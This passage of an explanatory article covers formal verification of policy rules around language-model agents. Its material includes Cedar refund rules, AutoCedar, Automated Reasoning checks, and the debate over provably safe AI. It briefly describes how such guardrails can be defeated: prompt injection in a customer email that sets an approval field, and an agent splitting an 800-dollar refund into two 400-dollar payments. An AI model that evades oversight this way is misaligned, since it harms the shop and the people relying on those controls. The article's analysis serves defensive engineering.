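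Those are small image classifiers, and proofs for large language models are much further away. The largest network in the 2026 verification competition, VGGNet16, is not a transformer, and the language model Kimi K2 has about 7,000 times as many weights. Bergsträßer and colleagues write that transformers "remain largely out of reach" of the verification tools that work on ordinary networks.

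## Verified policy rules around language-model agents

A deployed language model is too large for current verification tools, so an engineer who wants a proof about an agent has to verify a smaller component. The model only produces text. When an agent issues a refund, other software reads the model's text and calls a tool, a program that carries out the action. One option is to put a small set of rules in front of the tools and prove properties of those rules, without proving anything about the model.

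Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, offers two products of this kind. One, which left its trial period in March 2026, checks every tool call an agent makes, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The other, Automated Reasoning checks, compares a model's written answers with a company's rules.

### How Cedar decides

Customers write the rules for tool calls in Cedar, AWS's open-source language for stating who may do what. Each rule permits or forbids a type of request under certain conditions. Cedar allows a request if at least one "permit" rule matches it and no "forbid" rule does. It therefore refuses any request that no rule matches, and the order of the rules doesn't matter. Unlike IBM's rules, which could undo each other's results forever, Cedar rules change nothing and contain no loops, so a single formula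 can describe the whole decision.

*How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes a compiler that translates Cedar rules into formulas for SMT solvers. The encoding is sound and complete, so a formula allows exactly the requests that the rules allow. It is also decidable, so the solver cannot search forever, as a first-order prover can. *Cedar* (2024) reports that the designers modelled the language in the proof assistant Lean and proved important properties of the design. The program that makes the decisions is separate code, written in Rust.

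### A refund agent with two rules

Suppose an online shop lets an agent issue refunds under two rules.

- Permit a refund if the amount is at most 500 dollars.
- Permit a refund if the customer has Platinum status.

The shop wants to prove that the agent can never issue a refund above 500 dollars without a manager's approval. The rules only compare the amount with 500, so one yes/no variable, "over", is enough to represent it. The other variables are "platinum", "approved" and "allow". Since no rule forbids anything, Cedar allows a refund exactly when at least one of the two rules matches. Encoding this takes three clauses, and the negated property adds three more.

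1. not-allow or not-over or platinum
2. allow or over
3. allow or not-platinum
4. allow
5. over
6. not-approved

Resolving clause 1 with clauses 4 and 5 gives "platinum", which contradicts nothing. Setting allow, over and platinum to true and approved to false satisfies all six clauses. In this counterexample, a Platinum customer gets a refund of, say, 800 dollars that no manager has approved.

The obvious fix is to add "and a manager has approved" to the second rule. Cedar then allows a large refund only if the customer is Platinum and a manager has approved it, so the formula gains the clause "not-allow or not-over or approved". Resolving this clause with clauses 4, 5 and 6 gives the empty clause.

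The shop could instead leave the second rule unchanged and add a third that forbids any refund above 500 dollars without approval. A forbid rule overrides every permit rule, so this produces the same new clause, and the clause remains even if a colleague later adds a permit rule for damaged goods. With the first repair, a new permit rule could again allow refunds above 500 dollars without approval.

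But the forbid rule also has a weakness, because Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error, as *How We Built Cedar* explains. If a request lacks the "approved" field, Cedar ignores the second rule in the first repair and refuses the large refund. With the second repair, it ignores the forbid rule, so the Platinum rule allows the refund. To prevent this, an engineer can check the rules against a schema, which lists the fields that each request must have.

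The shop also has to check that ordinary refunds still work, because a rule set that refuses everything satisfies the property too.

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes checks that run automatically when a customer writes or installs rules. The checks detect a rule that never applies because it requires a customer to be both Gold and Platinum, and a permit rule for small refunds that a broader forbid rule cancels.

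The solver can also compare two versions of a rule set. In one example, a shop gives bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items, except for limited-edition products. Somebody then narrows the exception to orders of more than 200 items. The new rules allow a discount on an order of 73 limited-edition items, which the old rules did not, even though the added condition looks stricter.

The two faulty refund rules would pass the general checks, because each permits some refunds, neither permits all of them, and they don't conflict. The shop has to state its own property, which it can also write in Cedar, as a rule that permits only refunds that are at most 500 dollars or have approval. The solver can then determine whether the agent's rules ever allow a request that this rule doesn't.

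### Who says that the manager approved?

If the compiler and the solver are correct, the refutation proves a theorem about the repaired rules. The shop also assumes that every refund goes through the check and that the facts in each request are true, neither of which the solver verifies.

The first claim depends on how engineers connect the software, because a policy governs only the actions they route through it. In AWS's product, a gateway between the agent and its tools applies the rules and blocks every call that no rule permits.

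The second claim depends on where the facts come from. In AWS's discount example, the customer's tier comes from the token that identifies the logged-in user, which the model can't alter, but the quantity and product types come from the model's own tool call. If the refund agent fills in the "approved" field, the model may get it wrong, or it may follow an instruction in a customer's email to write "yes" (prompt injection). Cedar would then allow the refund, even though the theorem about the rules is still true.

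*NOMOS* (2026), a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls, accepts facts only from tool results and the user's messages, never from the model's own claims. For refunds, even the user's messages are a poor source, because the user is asking for the money. The approval should come from a record that only managers can change.

An agent can also defeat the purpose of a rule when every fact in its requests is true. It could refund 800 dollars in two payments of 400, and Cedar would allow both because it judges each request separately and keeps no record of earlier ones. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) note in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* that this is a limitation for agents that work in many steps. Other software could keep a running total and include it in each request. *Sapien* (2026) instead handles history in the policy language, whose policies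 describe permitted sequences of tool calls and can compare values from different calls.

*Soteria* (2026) checks an agent's whole plan before any of it runs. It follows each branch of the plan and collects the facts that must hold there, including facts about each tool's result taken from the tool's description. Before every tool call, these facts must imply the tool's stated precondition. Suppose a plan looks up the amount, asks a manager if it is above 500 dollars, stops if the manager refuses, and otherwise pays. At the payment step, the collected facts reduce to "not-over or approved". The payment tool's precondition fails only if "over" and "not-approved" both hold. Combining these with the collected facts gives the empty clause in two resolution steps, which proves that the precondition holds. If the plan did not stop after a refusal, the check would fail before any money moved.

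This proof relies on the tools' descriptions being accurate. If the approval tool returns "yes" whenever a manager fails to reply within an hour, the plan still passes the check, and the shop pays out without a manager's approval.

### Translating English into Cedar

Most companies have their rules only in English. AgentCore customers can ask a language model to translate them into Cedar. Cedar's validator and solver check the translation for errors, and their findings guide corrections. AWS claims that this loop significantly improves accuracy but gives no figures.

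Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), at the Stevens Institute of Technology, evaluated a more elaborate procedure in *AutoCedar*. In their system, a language model splits the requirements into single conditions, and a reviewer, either a person or another model, approves each one. Before the model writes the policy, the system calculates "floors", requests that the policy must allow, and "ceilings", which limit what it may allow. Cedar's solver then tests the policy against every floor and ceiling. If a test fails, the model receives any counterexample and an instruction to tighten or loosen the policy.

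The reviewer matters because the solver can't detect a misreading. In the researchers' example, a musician wants to let her band download her new album. A model might translate this as a test of whether the user's role is "band member", which would let members of every band download it. The later checks would use the same vocabulary, so none of them could detect the mistake.

To measure how often translation fails, Vatsa and colleagues built 200 cases covering 43 kinds of application. For each case, a conventional program compiled a structured specification into a reference policy, and a language model rewrote the specification in English. AutoCedar had to recover the policy from the English text and the schema. An answer counted as correct only if the solver verified that it allowed exactly the same requests as the reference. AutoCedar was correct in 178 cases (89 percent), while the same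 language model writing policies directly was correct in 132 (66 percent).

In three of the 22 failures, the system produced no policy. The other 19 are more worrying because their policies passed all of the system's own checks. Almost one in ten of the policies that passed was wrong. In 17 of the 19, the floors required the policy to allow requests that it should have refused.

All 19 errors came from wrong floors or ceilings. On a separate benchmark of 221 tasks that supplied the floors and ceilings, AutoCedar always found a policy that satisfied them. The researchers acknowledge that their English texts were clearer than real requirements documents, so the error rate in practice could be higher. They have not yet tested the system with human reviewers, who might catch some of the mistakes.

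Errors in the other direction are easy to mistake for safety. Mondl and colleagues at the company Sondera translated an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records into Cedar. Earlier researchers had programmed 23 of these rules by hand and reported no unsafe runs, but they counted only violations of those 23. When Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs on ordinary tasks, the Cedar rules blocked 94 to 100 percent of the runs in which the agent tried to change a record. They present this as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy.

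That may be right, since the two rules that blocked most often require the agent to restate which patient it is dealing with and to get confirmation before it writes. But the test measured coverage, not how many of the blocks were correct. A hospital would soon switch off rules that stopped nearly every change to a record, and Mondl and colleagues warn that overly strict policies lead developers to disable protections.

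### Checking answers instead of actions

Automated Reasoning checks apply a solver to a chatbot's answers. An, Bayless and colleagues, most of them at AWS, explain the method in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. A language model first translates a policy document into rules for an SMT solver, and the company's experts can correct the rules. When the chatbot answers a question, language models translate the exchange into premises P and a conclusion C.

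Suppose M stands for the rules, P for the premises and C for the answer's claim. The system first checks that P does not contradict M. The answer is then valid if the solver refutes "M and P and not-C", and invalid if it refutes "M and P and C". If the solver can refute neither, the answer depends on unstated information.

In the paper's example, a park charges 37.50 dollars in the low season. Seniors get 40 percent off but pay a 10 dollar processing fee, and a 10 percent tax is then added. A senior asks whether 35.40 dollars is enough, and the chatbot says no. That is correct for the usual price of 35.75 dollars, but the park also sells credit at 60 cents per dollar of value. Using credit reduces the senior discount to 25 percent, but 15 dollars of credit costs nine dollars, which brings the total down to 35.34. The solver finds that 35.40 dollars is too little without credit and enough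 with it, and reports that the chatbot's answer doesn't follow from the rules. Two Claude models accepted the answer when the researchers asked them to judge it.

The solver receives only the translation, so three language models translate each exchange separately, and the solver compares the results. By default, the system gives a verdict only if all three agree.

The researchers tested this on 563 answers to questions about 59 documents and ran each test three times. They created most of the incorrect answers mechanically, for example by removing a necessary condition. Nobody corrected the translated rules before the tests. The table compares the product with three alternatives, including LINC, an earlier system that uses a theorem prover.

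| Method | Incorrect answers approved (of 558) | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) |
|---|---|---|
| Solver, three translations that must agree | 10 | 169 |
| Solver, one translation | 27 | 317 |
| Language model as judge, three votes that must agree | 30 | 366 |
| LINC | 1 | 75 |

An and colleagues summarise the first row as soundness above 99 percent. They define soundness as the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals, so a checker that approved nothing would score 100 percent. In logic, a sound procedure makes no wrong approvals. About one in 18 of the 179 answers the system approved was wrong, compared with one in 13 of those the language-model judge approved. The system approved only 15 percent of the correct answers.

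The researchers argue that a low approval rate is acceptable because a chatbot can revise a rejected answer or pass the question to a person. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9 to 46 percent. But the checker itself approved the answers, so this doesn't show that all the revised answers were correct.

Correcting the rules by hand seems to help. For an airline's refund policy, several hours of work raised the share of correct answers the checker approved from 25 to 45.5 percent and reduced wrong approvals from two to none. One fault was a general rule that passengers who miss a flight get no refund. The policy's exception for people denied boarding was in a different section, and the translation had not connected the two. But the test included only 18 incorrect answers, and a checker that wrongly approved one in ten incorrect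 answers would still have about a 15 percent chance of rejecting them all.

Outsiders can't repeat the main test exactly, because the modified question set is not public. The product's marketing also claims more than these results support. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) promises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that answers follow a company's rules, but that description fits only the solver's step, not the translation.

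AWS's user documentation, *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, warns that a "valid" result covers only what the policy's variables express. A student's claim that "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" might pass if no variable records whether the note is genuine. The checks only report their findings, so the company using them needs its own software to block bad answers.

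Academic researchers working on similar translators are cautious too. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) advises against using its translator's output in safety-critical systems unless an independent expert has reviewed it, even when the output has passed the paper's own check.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a framework with three parts. A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world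 model. The proof may show only that the probability of harm is below some limit, rather than rule harm out.

The argument for this approach is that a proof covers every situation the world model describes, while testing covers only the situations somebody tries. Even an untrusted AI system could write the proofs if a proof checker verified them.

Tegmark describes what he calls a toy example in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. His group extracted the method a trained network had learned for adding numbers, rewrote it as a Python program, and proved in Dafny that it adds any numbers correctly. This goes further than putting rules around a model, because it replaces the learned component with a program that people can verify. Tegmark also proposes a ban on AGI without quantitative safety bounds, comparing it to the ban on selling medicines without them.

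In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the harms that matter most happen in the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a formal tool to show that bugs in the onboard software would not cause a failure. The proof did not cover the landing itself or a defective transistor. According to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20 percent of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

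Harm to people is harder still to specify. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. Misinformation may not even have a workable definition, because a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context.

One reader replied that Dickson was attacking a stronger claim than the proposals make. Proponents' examples include a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens, and computer chips that provably stop working outside a permitted area. Neither example requires simulating a body. The synthesiser could compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences, which is a check on symbols, like the limit on refunds.

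This reply makes the proof feasible by narrowing the proof's scope. A synthesiser that refuses every sequence on a list would still make a dangerous virus that nobody had listed, much as the refund rules allow two payments of 400 dollars. The narrower guarantee may still be valuable because it would stop anyone from ordering a known pathogen.

One could also seek a probability bound instead of certainty. Dickson objects that engineers' figures for real systems are estimates, usually based on past failures, and that even a 1 percent chance of producing a dangerous pathogen is much less reassuring than a guarantee. A proof can show that the bound follows from the world model, but checking whether the model is accurate requires observation.

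In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young argues that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental as well as practical, partly because even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete. That result alone is not decisive, because SAT is also NP-complete. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) supports formal verification as one method among several but thinks many papers claim too much for it.

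Defenders of the approach also reply that the rarity of such proofs today is weak evidence about the future, because AI will make them much easier to produce. The verified checkers written by Philipp's agents are evidence for this. But Dickson expects advanced AI to help with modelling the world only when it is too late. Making proofs easier to produce would not have corrected AutoCedar's 19 wrong policies, which had all passed the solver's checks. Somebody would have had to notice that the floors or ceilings did not match the English requirements.
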